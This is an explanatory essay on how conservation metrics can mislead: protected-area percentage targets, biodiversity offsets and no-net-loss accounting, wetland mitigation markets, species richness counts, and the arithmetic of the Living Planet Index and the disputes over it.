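Location bias makes reserves look more effective than they are. Suppose that over ten years the forest inside a country's reserves shrinks by 2%, while the forest outside shrinks by 12%. A simple comparison suggests that protection saved 10% of the forest in the reserves. But if the reserves are on steep land far from roads, much of that 10% would have survived anyway.

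Matching each protected plot with a similar unprotected one corrects for much of this. If the matched plots lost 5% of their forest, the best estimate is that protection saved 3%, less than a third of the simple comparison's estimate.

*Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* summarizes a separate study in which Joppa and Pfaff applied matching to 147 countries. In 80% of the countries, matching produced a lower estimate of the effect of protection than a simple comparison did. Reserves had still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of the countries.

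Matching can't correct for differences that researchers don't measure. If a government avoided creating reserves where a powerful company wanted to log, the matched plots may have been in more danger than the reserves. Loggers kept out of a reserve may also move to the matched plots. Either problem would make the reserves look more effective than they are.

### Did the targets cause the bias?

Barnes and colleagues attribute the pull towards cheap land to Goodhart's law, and they describe several other ways a percentage target can backfire. Small, threatened sites may wait for protection while officials pursue large, easy ones. A government may lose interest once it reaches the target. Each new reserve can also use up some of the public's goodwill, leaving less for a site that needs protection more. Poor choices are hard to undo because reserves are nearly permanent.

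The evidence from land doesn't show that the target caused the bias. Joppa and Pfaff used data from 2007, three years before countries adopted the 17% target, and Venter and colleagues found a similar bias in older and newer reserves. An earlier goal of protecting 10% of each ecological region by 2010 complicates the comparison, since governments were already under some pressure to meet percentages. But the simplest explanation is that governments had always preferred cheap land and the 17% target didn't change this. In that case, the percentage was a poor metric from the start, whether or not the target later made it worse.

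The marine evidence fits Goodhart's law better. Governments protected nearly 6.3 million square kilometres of national waters between 2008 and 2013, but only 9.4% of this was in highly threatened regions, according to Kuempel and colleagues. The share for all marine reserves in 2013 was 21%, which implies that it was higher still for older reserves. The decline came around the time countries adopted the 10% target for the sea. However, a few very large reserves could explain the decline, and governments might have created them without a target.

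### How to spend a million dollars

In *The mismeasure of conservation*, Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021) examined the area-based targets that countries were then negotiating for after 2020. They argue that a basic purpose of reserves is conservation impact, and that the targets overwhelmingly used measures that don't inform decision-makers about that impact and may divert money from achieving it.

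The extent of protected land doesn't show whether the places under threat are protected, because a hectare counts the same whether or not anyone would have cleared it. Representation, meaning how well reserves cover the full range of ecosystems and species, is a better guide in one respect, because a government can't improve it by protecting only mountaintops. But a government can still choose the least threatened part of each ecosystem.

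An example with invented numbers shows how far the area protected can diverge from the impact of protecting it. An agency has $1 million to protect either a large remote forest or a small one near a farming frontier.

| | Remote forest | Frontier forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hectare | $10 | $200 |
| Area protected | 100,000 hectares | 5,000 hectares |
| Yearly risk of clearing without protection | 0.1% | 3% |
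| Loss avoided in 10 years | about 1,000 hectares | about 1,300 hectares |
| Loss avoided in 50 years | about 4,900 hectares | about 3,900 hectares |

Each year's risk applies only to the forest still standing, so without protection about 74% of the frontier forest (0.97¹⁰) would remain after ten years. Protection avoids the loss of the other 26%, and some biodiversity offsets count this kind of avoided loss as a gain.

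The remote forest adds twenty times as much to the agency's protected area but prevents about a quarter less clearing in the first decade. This comparison assumes that protection works perfectly and that every hectare is equally valuable. If the frontier forest held more threatened species, the case for protecting it would be stronger. But frontier land is harder to defend. If rangers there stopped only three quarters of the clearing, the two options would save about the same area in ten years.

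The result also depends on how far ahead the agency looks. After about 31 years, protecting the remote forest will have saved more hectares than protecting the frontier forest, which can save at most 5,000.

### The case for a simple percentage

Remote land may not stay safe. Suppose a new road reaches the remote forest after five years and raises its yearly risk of clearing from 0.1% to 1%. Protecting it would then prevent about 5,400 hectares of clearing in the first decade, four times as much as protecting the frontier forest. The agency would also have bought the land while it was cheap.

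Some conservation programmes deliberately protect places that face little threat now. National Geographic's Pristine Seas, for example, looks for places where a large marine reserve is politically easy to create and threats are likely to spread later. Kuempel and colleagues accept that this will probably bring significant long-term benefits. Critics reply that it can divert money from places that need protection immediately and may have nothing left to save if protection is delayed.

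An agency needs a forecast of where threats will spread to choose between the two strategies. Pressey and colleagues argue that predicting impact across places and over time is feasible. A percentage target doesn't require such a forecast, so a government gets the same credit for a remote reserve that will soon be in danger as for one that never will be.

Defenders of area targets also point out that governments respond to them. Tom Dillon, who leads conservation work at the Pew Charitable Trusts, says in Pew's *A global agreement for conservation* that countries in the convention "really do try to meet targets that the convention adopts". Pew campaigned for the 30% target. More than 50 countries and territories now report protecting or conserving at least 30% of their land and inland waters, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026*. At sea, however, existing commitments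 would bring coverage to only about 12% by 2030.

These totals don't show how many reserves the targets produced, since some countries would have created theirs anyway. But a simple percentage target would be hard to replace. Barnes and colleagues want targets based on outcomes instead, but acknowledge that slow ecological responses and a shortage of cheap monitoring methods are obstacles.

### What counts as protected?

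Even a well-placed reserve prevents no damage if nobody enforces its rules. Conservationists use the term "paper park" for a reserve that exists in law but has little or no management. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that only 30% of marine reserves have enough capacity to manage their waters effectively. Area targets can worsen this shortage, because a government that adds reserves without adding money spreads the same staff over a larger area.

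Nobody knows how well most marine protected areas work, because their management has not been assessed. Protected areas covered 8.6% of the ocean in 2024. According to figures reported by WeAreAquaculture, those with assessed management covered only 1.3%, or about 15% of the protected total. Many of the others may be well run, but they count towards the target whether or not they are.

Many marine reserves, particularly in Europe, allow the most damaging activity, bottom trawling, in at least part of their waters. Trawlers drag heavy nets across the seabed, where they can destroy corals and sponges that take decades to regrow. Kuempel and colleagues treated fishing as a threat that a reserve can stop, but even a well-placed reserve doesn't stop it if trawlers are allowed in.

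Only 3.3% of the ocean is "truly off-limits", about a third of the area that counts as protected or conserved, according to the trade article *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026). Wildlife may still be healthy in the parts of the remaining area where local people fish lightly, but the 10% figure doesn't distinguish those places from trawling grounds.

The 30% target also counts "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs), which are places that benefit nature even if people manage them for other reasons (Mongabay, 2026). A valley that a water company keeps forested to protect its reservoir might qualify. OECMs add 1.09 percentage points to land coverage and 0.22 points to ocean coverage, according to Protected Planet.

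Leaving these places out would ignore habitat that people are already looking after, often without help from a conservation agency. But when a government adds the valley to its list, the country's percentage rises even though nothing in the valley has changed. The listing has an impact only if it later prevents harm, such as by stopping the company from selling the timber. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, countries are still at an early stage of monitoring OECMs, so it may be hard to tell how often this happens.

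## Does no-net-loss accounting stop the loss of habitat?

A country can meet a target for protected area while developers clear habitat outside the protected areas. A no-net-loss policy also accounts for this clearing, by requiring equal gains elsewhere for any habitat a development destroys. Developers supply most of these gains through biodiversity offsets, such as restoring a drained marsh to make up for one they filled in.

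At least 37 countries have laws that require or allow offsets for some kinds of damage, according to *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, by Maron, von Hase and colleagues. Bull and Strange mapped 12,983 offset projects in *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies*. They estimated that the projects cover about 154,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of England and Wales, though the total could be as little as 89,000.

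### How habitat becomes a score

Offsetting should be the last step in what planners call the mitigation hierarchy. A road builder should first route the road around a wood. If that is impossible, the builder should narrow the road to reduce the damage, then replant the ground that construction tore up. The builder should offset only the damage that remains. The order matters because a replacement wood may fail or take decades to grow.

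To judge whether a replacement is big enough, a regulator needs a common unit for the habitat lost and the habitat gained. England requires most developments to produce a 10% "biodiversity net gain", which developers calculate in biodiversity units:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Rarer and richer habitat types score higher for distinctiveness. A surveyor rates the condition. Strategic significance is higher where local plans identify a site as important for nature. *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) explains that the formula for new or improved habitat also accounts for how hard the habitat is to create, how long it takes to reach its target condition and how far it is from the habitat that was lost. These risk multipliers reduce the units a developer can claim.

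In an example with invented scores, a developer builds on 10 hectares of poor grassland that scores 2 for distinctiveness, 1 for condition and 1 for strategic significance. This destroys 20 units, so the developer must provide 22 to achieve a 10% gain. A new wildflower meadow has a distinctiveness of 6 and a target condition of 2, which makes 12 units per hectare, and the risk multipliers halve this to 6. The developer can therefore meet the requirement with 3.7 hectares of meadow on land that scored nothing before, even though the total area of habitat falls by almost two thirds.

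That might be a good exchange for wild plants and a bad one for birds that need large open fields. The formula can't distinguish the two outcomes because its inputs don't include counts of animals or plants. Two ponds of the same size, type and condition in equally significant places score the same, even if only one has newts. The Scottish Government's *Measuring biodiversity*, which assessed an earlier version of the metric, describes it as a proxy and not a direct measure of biodiversity.

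The new meadow's 22 units are also a forecast. The developer destroys the grassland now, but the meadow will be worth 22 units only if somebody sows it, manages it and gets it to the promised condition. Multipliers can allow for an average rate of failure, but they don't ensure that a particular developer does the work. No multiplier can compensate for the loss of an irreplaceable habitat, and *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2026) has a separate procedure for recording such habitats.

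### Saving habitat that nobody was going to clear

Many offsets protect existing habitat rather than creating or improving any. In these averted-loss offsets, the developer counts as a gain the habitat that would have disappeared without protection.

In a hypothetical case, a mine destroys 100 hectares of forest. Its owner offers to protect another forest and assumes that, without protection, people would clear 3% of it each year. At that rate, 46% would be gone after 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰), so protecting 219 hectares would save 100. If the real rate were only 0.2% a year, protecting those 219 hectares would save less than 9, and the owner would have to protect more than 2,500 to save 100.

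| Hectares of forest | If 3% a year is right | If the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, both sites | 319 | 319 |
| After 20 years, with the mine and the offset | 219 | 219 |
| After 20 years, with neither | 219 | 310 |
| Net effect of the mine and the offset | 0 | −91 |

In the table, protection is assumed to work perfectly, and the forest on the mine site is assumed to have survived if there were no mine. Even in the first column, where the owner's assumption is correct, the forest ends up 100 hectares smaller than it started. The offset achieves no net loss only relative to a future in which the forest would have shrunk anyway.

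Maron and colleagues call this a relative outcome and accept that it can be a valid aim, since developers compensate only for the damage their own projects cause. But it conflicts with any policy that aims for nature to recover. Like the baselines for carbon credits, it also rewards exaggeration, because a developer who overstates the threat to a forest needs to protect less of it. An estimate of the threat can also be too high because it overlooks existing offset rules. If those rules would have required whoever cleared the protected forest to offset that loss too, protecting it adds nothing.

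England avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline. Developers there must end up with more units than existed before they built, so they have to create or improve habitat and can't claim credit for leaving existing habitat alone. Maron and colleagues report that English officials chose this approach after seeing averted-loss schemes fail in Australia. But a fixed baseline gives no credit for protecting a forest that really is about to be cleared.

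One of the most thorough evaluations that Maron and colleagues reviewed found that a large mine in Madagascar was on track to achieve no net loss of forest through averted-loss offsets. This was possible only because people were clearing the surrounding region very fast. The evaluators could not tell what had happened to the many local species that the mine's operator had also promised to protect.

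### What happened at the offset sites

For *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019) searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 studies that had observed the results of no-net-loss policies. These studies reported no net loss for about a third of the policies and individual offsets they covered, mostly in wetlands. Most studies judged success by area, so even a third may be an overestimate. Two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but none of the four forest studies reported success, nor did any study of averted-loss offsets. The evidence is limited to five countries and about 2% of the known area of offsets.

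The most common explanation for success was a high multiplier, which required developers to provide a much larger area than they destroyed. But a multiplier can't increase the total area of habitat if the offset only protects what is already there. In one Florida river basin, developers destroyed 1,412 hectares and provided nearly eight times as much in offsets. The basin still had a net loss because the offsets mainly protected existing land. In New South Wales, offsets under the state's native vegetation law covered 83,459 hectares, almost four times the area cleared. These offsets were also mainly for protecting existing land, and satellite data showed a net loss of native vegetation.

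Maron and colleagues, one of whom led the 2019 review, cite more rigorous evaluations that compared offset sites with similar land. Averted-loss offsets, which rely on promises not to clear land, produced no additional gain in New South Wales and little in Victoria. Offsets intended to increase vegetation where there was little did produce additional gains. This suggests that the Australian schemes failed largely because they accepted promises not to clear land, and that replanting is a sounder basis for an offset.

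Replacing habitat for a particular species can be harder than regrowing vegetation. When builders widened the Hume Highway in New South Wales, they put up nest boxes to replace the tree hollows used by superb parrots and squirrel gliders. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues recorded this as another failure, based on how many boxes and hollows the animals occupied, though the boxes had been up for only about a year and a half.

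### The American wetland programme

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush made "no net loss" of wetlands a goal of his administration. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who wants to fill in a wetland generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can require the developer to restore or create wetland in return.

At first most developers did this work themselves, often next to the building site. Later many bought credits, which are certified gains from restoration projects called wetland mitigation banks. Regulators can define a credit by area or by a wetland's functions, such as filtering water or sheltering wildlife. Area is easy to verify, but an acre of farm pond then counts the same as an acre of old swamp. A functional score can distinguish them, but only by the functions the regulator chose to include.

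The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) concluded that the programme was not meeting the goal of no net loss of wetland functions, although it could not say how large the shortfall was. From 1993 to 2000, the Corps let developers fill about 24,000 acres of wetland a year and required them to provide 42,000 acres a year in compensation. If developers had complied, the country would have gained about 1.8 acres for each acre lost. But the Council couldn't tell from the Corps' data whether the new wetlands existed, and other research suggested that developers often never started the work or failed to meet their permits' conditions.

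Even developers who complied could produce poor wetlands. Many natural wetlands dry out for part of the year, and some don't meet the legal test for a wetland in a dry year. Developers worried that their sites would fail this test, so they often built permanently flooded ponds, sometimes in places where a seasonally flooded wetland would have done more good. Inspectors seldom monitored a site for more than five years, though some restored wetlands need up to 20 years to work properly. Nobody yet knew how to restore fens and bogs effectively.

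The regulators set stricter and more uniform standards in 2008. A later evaluation, cited by Maron and colleagues, found that most of the wetland area gained at mitigation banks would probably not have appeared without the offset rules. Most offsets have weaker evidence of additionality. The wetland area lost still exceeded the area gained by an average of 1,600 acres a year, and the evaluators could not assess the quality of the new wetlands.

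### How ponds turned a loss into a gain

In March 2006 the US government announced a net gain of 191,800 acres of wetlands between 1998 and 2004, the first since its records began in 1954 (Department of the Interior, *Secretaries Norton And Johanns Commend Gains In U.S. Wetlands*, 2006). The table compares that period with the one covered by the latest federal inventory, *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States* (Lang, Ingebritsen and Griffin, 2024).

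| Change in acres | 1998–2004 | 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Swamps, marshes and other vegetated wetland | −523,500 | −670,000 |
| Ponds and other wetland without vegetation | +715,300 | +488,000 |
| All wetland | +191,800 | −221,000 |

The later total also includes about 40,000 acres of lost farmed wetland, which belongs to neither group.

The ponds in the earlier period included water traps on golf courses, ornamental ponds in housing estates and basins for storm water. In the federal inventory for 1998 to 2004, Dahl (2006) acknowledged that the gains would not have exceeded the losses without these ponds, and that some ponds would not perform all the functions of a vegetated wetland. Julie Sibbing of the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, called the data "greatly manipulated and misread", according to ENR's *Wetlands Report Sees Acreage Gain*. "Misread" is fairer than "manipulated",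 because the government had used the same definition of a wetland in every inventory. Its press release reported the loss of swamp and marsh alongside the gain in ponds, but presented the net gain as a milestone.

The gain didn't last. The country had a net loss of 62,300 acres between 2004 and 2009, according to the Department of the Interior, and the annual rate of loss then rose by more than half. In nearly 70 years of records, the country has met the goal of no net loss only in the early 2000s, and only because the total included ponds.

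Natural ponds made up only 49,000 of the 455,000 acres of pond added between 2009 and 2019. More than half of the increase was on farms. About 106,000 acres of vegetated wetland became ponds, so some ponds replaced the same habitat whose loss they helped offset in the national total. The difference between vegetated wetland and pond matters for wildlife. Several species of rail, a marsh bird, are declining, while most ducks that use both marshes and open water are stable or increasing. In the preface to the latest inventory, Deb Haaland, then Secretary of the Interior, called for a stricter goal of no net loss of vegetated wetlands.

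The inventory covers losses from every cause, so these figures don't measure how well developers compensate for their own damage. Between 2009 and 2019, the country lost a net 211,000 acres of vegetated freshwater wetland to farming, 107,000 to tree plantations, and 115,000 to urban and rural development combined. According to Maron and colleagues, most damage to nature carries no duty to offset it, even where offset laws exist. The country can therefore keep losing marshes even if developers offset every acre on their permits.

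### Florida's wetland market

In Florida, state inspectors score each wetland's ecological and hydrological functions and convert the result into a single number of credits. A developer can destroy a wetland after buying enough credits from a bank in the same hydrological region, which may extend far beyond the building site.

Aronoff and Rafey (2023), in *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, compiled the state's credit sales from 1995 to 2018. Credits sold for an average of $88,000, while banks reported costs of about $24,000 per credit. The economists used a model of supply and demand to estimate that trading produced $2.4 billion in private gains by 2020, compared with conserving the original wetlands. Land near cities is worth far more to builders than remote pasture is to farmers, so buyers and sellers of credits both profit when wetland on remote pasture replaces wetland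 near cities.

The move also takes wetlands away from houses they protected by absorbing floodwater. Developers mostly built on wetlands in areas that were already densely developed, while banks restored wetlands on the rural fringe. The state's score doesn't directly account for how much nearby property a wetland protects, so a trade could be equal by that score and still leave a neighbourhood more likely to flood.

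Aronoff and Rafey estimate that taxing each development according to the local flood risk it creates would have prevented $1.6 billion in flood damage, almost 80% of the total, and kept more than two thirds of the private gains. This implies total flood damage of about $2 billion, which would equal most of what traders gained.

The result depends heavily on how much flood protection a wetland provides. Estimates from a national study by Taylor and Druckenmiller (2022), applied to Florida, are more than ten times as high as Aronoff and Rafey's. Aronoff and Rafey argue that their own method fits Florida's floods better, but if the national estimates are closer to the truth, the damage far exceeds the gains. Their paper discloses that members of Aronoff's immediate family held investments in two Florida wetland banks during the research.

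Both sides can find support in the study. Mitigation Banking Inc.'s *New Economic Research Confirms the Value of Florida’s Wetland Mitigation Banking Market* emphasises the economic value. Aronoff told MIT that the tax is "an implementable thing" and that a policy should weigh development against flood risk instead of banning either. But the $2.4 billion measures how cheaply developers complied with the rules. The economists accept the state's score for everything except flooding, so their estimate can't show whether a restored wetland supports the wildlife that the old one did.

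### The case for offsets

Defenders of offsets argue that people need roads, homes and wind farms, and that much of the damage would happen with or without an offset policy. Requiring compensation at least makes developers pay for that damage, and the cost can persuade them to do less of it. In one study, developers used software that showed how their offset bill changed as they rearranged a project, and their final plans did substantially less harm than their first ones.

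Critics call offsets a "licence to trash" because regulators may approve projects they would once have refused. The evidence is mixed. In parts of Australia and North America, offsetting quickly became more common than avoiding damage. However, studies in New South Wales and Florida found that rates of damage did not change when offset policies began. These findings count against the critics' fear, but they also provide no evidence that the policies deterred land clearing.

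Maron and colleagues add that offsets may look worse than other conservation measures partly because they have a clearer standard to meet. Nobody expects a new reserve to produce an exact amount of benefit. In a recent analysis of many kinds of conservation, about a third of the measures showed no evidence of working. The reviewers accept that the comparison is limited, because a reserve that achieves nothing wastes money and an opportunity, whereas a failed offset has already allowed somebody to destroy habitat.

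Most of the remedies have been known for more than a decade, and the reviewers blame politics for the slow progress. Developers help shape the rules and want cheap offsets, while monitoring and enforcement make up a large part of the cost. Victoria weakened its goal from a net gain to no net loss. Even with better rules, many places don't have enough land to offset all the building they plan.

### The dispute over biodiversity credits

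Biodiversity credits extend the same accounting to buyers who may not have destroyed anything. A company could buy them to support conservation or improve its environmental record. The main advocates are the International Advisory Panel on Biodiversity Credits, which the British and French governments launched in 2023, the UN-backed Biodiversity Credit Alliance, and the World Economic Forum. These three bodies have published a joint framework for "high-integrity" markets. They argue that strict standards would direct private money to vital ecosystems and benefit the Indigenous peoples and local communities who look after them. Large conservation groups, including The Nature Conservancy and WWF, have also supported biodiversity credits.

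In October 2026, as governments met in Yerevan, Spash and Hache's *Biodiversity Credits* (2026) attacked the framework as a redesign of biodiversity offsets that does not address the causes of extinction. The Green Finance Observatory's *Biodiversity Offsets and Credits lack "High Integrity"* makes a similar case. Hache belongs to that organisation, so the two papers are not independent.

The Green Finance Observatory argues that philanthropy is too small to sustain a market in credits, so most buyers will want them to compensate for damage, whatever the sellers intend. Maron and colleagues, who are much less hostile to markets, also expect most demand to come from companies trying to balance their harm. Demand that depends on regulation can also disappear. The Observatory notes that less than two years after England made net gain compulsory, the government changed the law to let some developers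 pay into a conservation fund instead of arranging their own offsets.

The critics also object that the framework allows sellers to issue credits before anyone has measured a benefit, and that it includes "maintenance credits" for places under no short-term threat. Paying people who have looked after a forest for generations is fair, and it may protect the forest if a threat arises later. But such a credit lacks additionality as long as the forest would have survived without it. A company that uses one to offset a marsh it has filled in still causes a net loss of habitat.

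Maron and colleagues worry that companies will abandon true offsets for credits with looser rules. They report a suggestion that credits are least risky when companies use them for supply-chain damage they can't trace to a particular place. These companies can still pay for conservation, but they can't claim to have balanced the loss because they don't know what they destroyed.

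## Can species counts and biodiversity indices rise while nature declines?

England's habitat score doesn't count plants or animals, so an obvious fix would be to count species directly. Ecologists call the number of species in a place its species richness. They measure it locally (in a single meadow or reef), regionally (across an island or a country) and globally. These counts can move in opposite directions. A plant that disappears from one meadow may survive in the next, so the global count falls only when a species disappears from the last place it lives, such as a single island.

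### An island that gains species

Suppose an island has 100 native plant species. Ten of them die out, and settlers bring in 60 others that spread into the wild. The island now has 150 species. But if the ten lost plants grew nowhere else, the world has ten fewer species, because the 60 introduced species already existed elsewhere.

Now add a second island that has 100 different native species and the same history, including the same 60 newcomers.

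| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Species on each island | 100 | 150 |
| Species on the two islands together | 200 | 240 |
| Species found on both islands | 0 | 60 |
| Native species lost from the world | 0 | 20 |

The local and regional counts both rise while the global count falls. The islands have also grown more alike, since they used to share no species and now share a quarter of their species.

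Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008) that the number of plant species on oceanic islands has roughly doubled since Europeans arrived. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species and about as many introduced ones that grow wild, and it has lost only three natives. Birds have fared much worse, but on many oceanic islands introductions have roughly balanced extinctions, so the number of bird species has changed little.

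The small number of plant extinctions is partly good news, but plants can take a long time to die out. A few old trees may stand for centuries after their seedlings stop surviving. Brummitt, Bachman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Green Plants in the Red* that island plants are often found nowhere else and are more likely to be threatened, especially by invasive species.

### Why local counts may not fall

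Local species counts can hold steady on average while species die out globally, because a few widespread species can replace many rare ones at different sites. Mark Vellend and colleagues (2013) pooled repeat surveys of more than 16,000 vegetation plots and found no average change in the number of plant species. Maria Dornelas and colleagues (2014) found no systematic loss of species in 100 long-running surveys of plants and animals.

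Andrew Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) objected that the surveyed sites did not represent the world, because ecologists had done too little monitoring in many of the places that people were changing most. Short surveys also make trends hard to detect, a problem that Cortés-Guzmán, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) have since taken up in *Robust estimates of biodiversity change require high-resolution time series*. Some surveys also began after a disturbance, so they recorded the recovery but not the loss. For example, if loggers clear a wood in 1950 and ecologists start counting in 1960, the record will show only gains.

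Even with a perfect sample, a species count doesn't show whether the species have changed. If eight new species replace eight of the 20 in a pond, its richness stays the same, but 40% of its original species are gone. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues therefore argued in *Biodiversity change is uncoupled from species richness trends* (2018) that monitoring should measure turnover, the extent to which the species in a place have been replaced. They added that new species often arrive before the old ones disappear, so richness can rise for a while in a place that is deteriorating. Dornelas and colleagues had found substantial turnover in their surveys, even though the average count was steady.

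Turnover is also ambiguous, because a wood's species change both when it degrades and when it recovers from logging. A manager needs to know which species came and went.

Newer studies have found less evidence than many ecologists expected that the species in different places are becoming more alike. Shane Blowes and colleagues (2024) examined several hundred groups of sites and most often found no change. The average trend was weakly towards similarity, mostly in species lists covering large areas and long periods. François Keck and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,000 published studies to compare sites altered by people with less disturbed ones. The altered sites had fewer species and a different mix of them, but were not generally more like one another.

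Keck and colleagues found lower richness at sites under human pressure, which is compatible with the steady averages in the earlier surveys. They compared these sites with less disturbed ones to estimate the effect of that pressure. The earlier surveys averaged changes over time, and those averages depend on which sites ecologists happened to monitor and whether those sites were deteriorating or recovering.

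### Should introduced species count?

If the count left out the 60 newcomers, the invented island's richness would have fallen from 100 to 90.

In *Do non-native species contribute to biodiversity?* (2018), Martin Schlaepfer argued for including introduced species in biodiversity indices. They are living parts of an ecosystem, and some of them support native species. In the American Southwest, for example, the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, often nests in tamarisk, a shrub introduced from Eurasia. On an islet off Mauritius, conservationists replaced extinct native tortoises with giant tortoises from Aldabra, and these now spread the seeds of a native ebony. An index that excludes all introduced species would not show the harm of removing them.

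Saltz and Cohen (2025), in *On the normative roles of biodiversity and naturalness in conservation*, argue that if more diversity were always better, an invasion by non-native species would be an improvement, and managers ought to introduce more of them. They work within the school of thought that values nature for its own sake, and they propose that its ultimate value is naturalness, meaning the degree to which it is free from human influence. Measures of biodiversity then serve a purpose like that of blood pressure or temperature readings, which a doctor uses to judge a patient's health but doesn't try to make as high as possible.

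In Saltz and Cohen's scheme, conservationists pursue naturalness through three principles: leaving an ecosystem alone, keeping its structure and functions complete, and preserving its ability to withstand disturbance. These principles can conflict. For example, introducing tortoises to an island interferes with it but may restore a missing function. Saltz and Cohen leave such conflicts to case-by-case judgement, which they say "resists formalization". This gives a government no number to use as a target, though it may be sound ethics. People who don't regard naturalness as the ultimate value also have no reason to accept the scheme.

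Publishing separate counts of native and introduced species would show what had happened on the island, but not how much the ten lost plants mattered. *Global Metrics for Terrestrial Biodiversity* (Burgess, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 573 metrics and distinguished those that measure intactness from those that measure significance. An intactness metric compares a place with its own past, so it would register the loss of a tenth of the native plants. A significance metric would give the loss more weight if those plants grew nowhere else.

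Whether to count non-native species also affects published figures. The Living Planet Index, the best-known measure of trends in wildlife populations, now includes only species considered native where they were monitored, according to its *LPR2024 Technical Supplement* (2024). The reported decline grew from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024, and Our World in Data (2024) attributes much of the difference to this change.

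### How the Living Planet Index works

Anyone who combines species into an index has to decide how far one species' gain makes up for another's loss. Hatfield and Carroll (2022), in *Details in decline(s)?*, ask whether a 20% increase in giant pandas would offset a 20% decrease in cheetahs. The Living Planet Index uses a formula to weigh such gains against losses.

WWF conceived the Living Planet Index in 1997, mainly to communicate global trends to the public, and now publishes it with the Zoological Society of London. It tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, where a population is one species in one location. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

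The 73% figure is the average decline across the populations in the index, not the share of the world's wild animals that has been lost or the share of species that are declining. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that 50% of the index's 35,803 populations shrank, 43% grew and 7% were stable. The average can still fall steeply because the declines were proportionally larger than the increases.

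The index uses a geometric mean. For each population, divide the final size by the starting size to get a ratio r. For n populations,

index = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose nine populations rise by 50% and one falls by 99%. The index is (1.5⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10), or about 0.91, a decline of 9%. But if each population started with 1,000 animals, the total number of animals rose by 35%, from 10,000 to 13,510.

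There are good reasons to use the geometric mean. If one population doubles and another halves, it shows no change, while an ordinary average of the ratios shows a 25% gain. It also keeps common species from outweighing rare ones, because it measures proportional change rather than the number of animals. And a conservation index ought to register the near-disappearance of one population in ten.

But the same property can make the index rise while most populations decline. If nine populations fall by 30% and the tenth grows from 10 animals to 1,000, the index rises by 15%. Someone who wanted to raise the index could therefore focus on a tiny population that was easy to increase.

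The real index would be harder to move because each year it averages growth rates in stages, first across the populations of a species, then across species, broad animal groups, regions of the world, and finally land, fresh water and sea. The result multiplies the previous year's value. Animal groups and regions with more species count for more, which partly corrects for the large share of data from Europe and North America. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) report that this weighting changed the decline for 1970 to 2012 from 20% to 58%.

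### The dispute over the 73%

*Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the index depends on a few populations. An earlier edition of the index had shown a decline of more than 50%. Removing the 354 populations that had declined most, 2.4% of the 14,700 total, changed this to slight growth. Removing the worst cases is bound to raise an average, and removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations deepened the decline to 71%. But the test does establish that a small minority of populations largely determines the result.

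They then used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones. About 1% of populations were in clusters of extreme decline, and the 98.6% with typical trends showed no overall change. Despite this stable average, declines were widespread in some groups, including land birds in the Indo-Pacific. Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022) replied in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* that the method was too insensitive to support the study's conclusion, since it would also fail to detect global warming in temperature data.

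Most of the extreme trends came from populations that researchers had counted only a few times. Some of these trends may be errors. Others may be real collapses with few counts, since researchers may stop counting once the animals are nearly gone.

Other critics have examined the arithmetic. Buschke, Hagan and colleagues, in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, showed that random fluctuations could make the index fall even when populations were stable overall. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, think those simulations were unrealistic and defend the geometric mean, but they found other problems:

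- **Sparse counts.** Suppose a stable population has three animals. One pair of surveys finds three and then five, while another finds three and then one. The errors are equal in size, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is 0.75. The index therefore falls by a quarter although nothing has changed.
- **Zeros.** A population that reaches zero would reduce the whole geometric mean to zero. To avoid this, the index adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in its record. Zeros are more common at the end of a record than at the start, so this choice tends to deepen the decline. Leaving zeros out reduced the global decline from 67% to 48%.
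- **Thin early data.** For 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians on land in Europe and northern Asia. Without those four records, the region's index went from a 17% decline to a 72% increase.

The index's producers responded in a preprint by McRae, Marconi and colleagues, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They had already excluded the vipers from the global index in 2020. They also tried starting the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 and got roughly the same annual decline of 2.5–2.8%, which suggests that thin data from the 1970s don't explain the trend.

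They argue that some zeros record real local extinctions, which an index of decline shouldn't ignore. The critics had also switched off a setting that limits the change in any one year to a factor of ten, which exaggerated the effect of their corrections. Toszogyova and colleagues would analyse extinctions separately, so the disagreement is more about whether this formula can handle extinctions than about whether they matter.

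The producers' best argument is that the critics' cleaner data cover the tropics much less well, and declines may be worse there. The critics dropped zeros and sparse records, which removed 79% of the land populations from Central and South America but only 21% of those from most of North America. Weighting can't fully correct for this, because it makes the few remaining tropical populations count for even more.

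Nobody has a complete count of the world's vertebrates to show which version is closer to the truth. Toszogyova and colleagues acknowledge that the real situation may be no better than the index suggests, since people cleared many habitats before anyone had counted the animals there. WWF says that extinction risk, ecosystem intactness and the record of known extinctions also point to decline. These measures support the direction of the trend but not the 73% figure.

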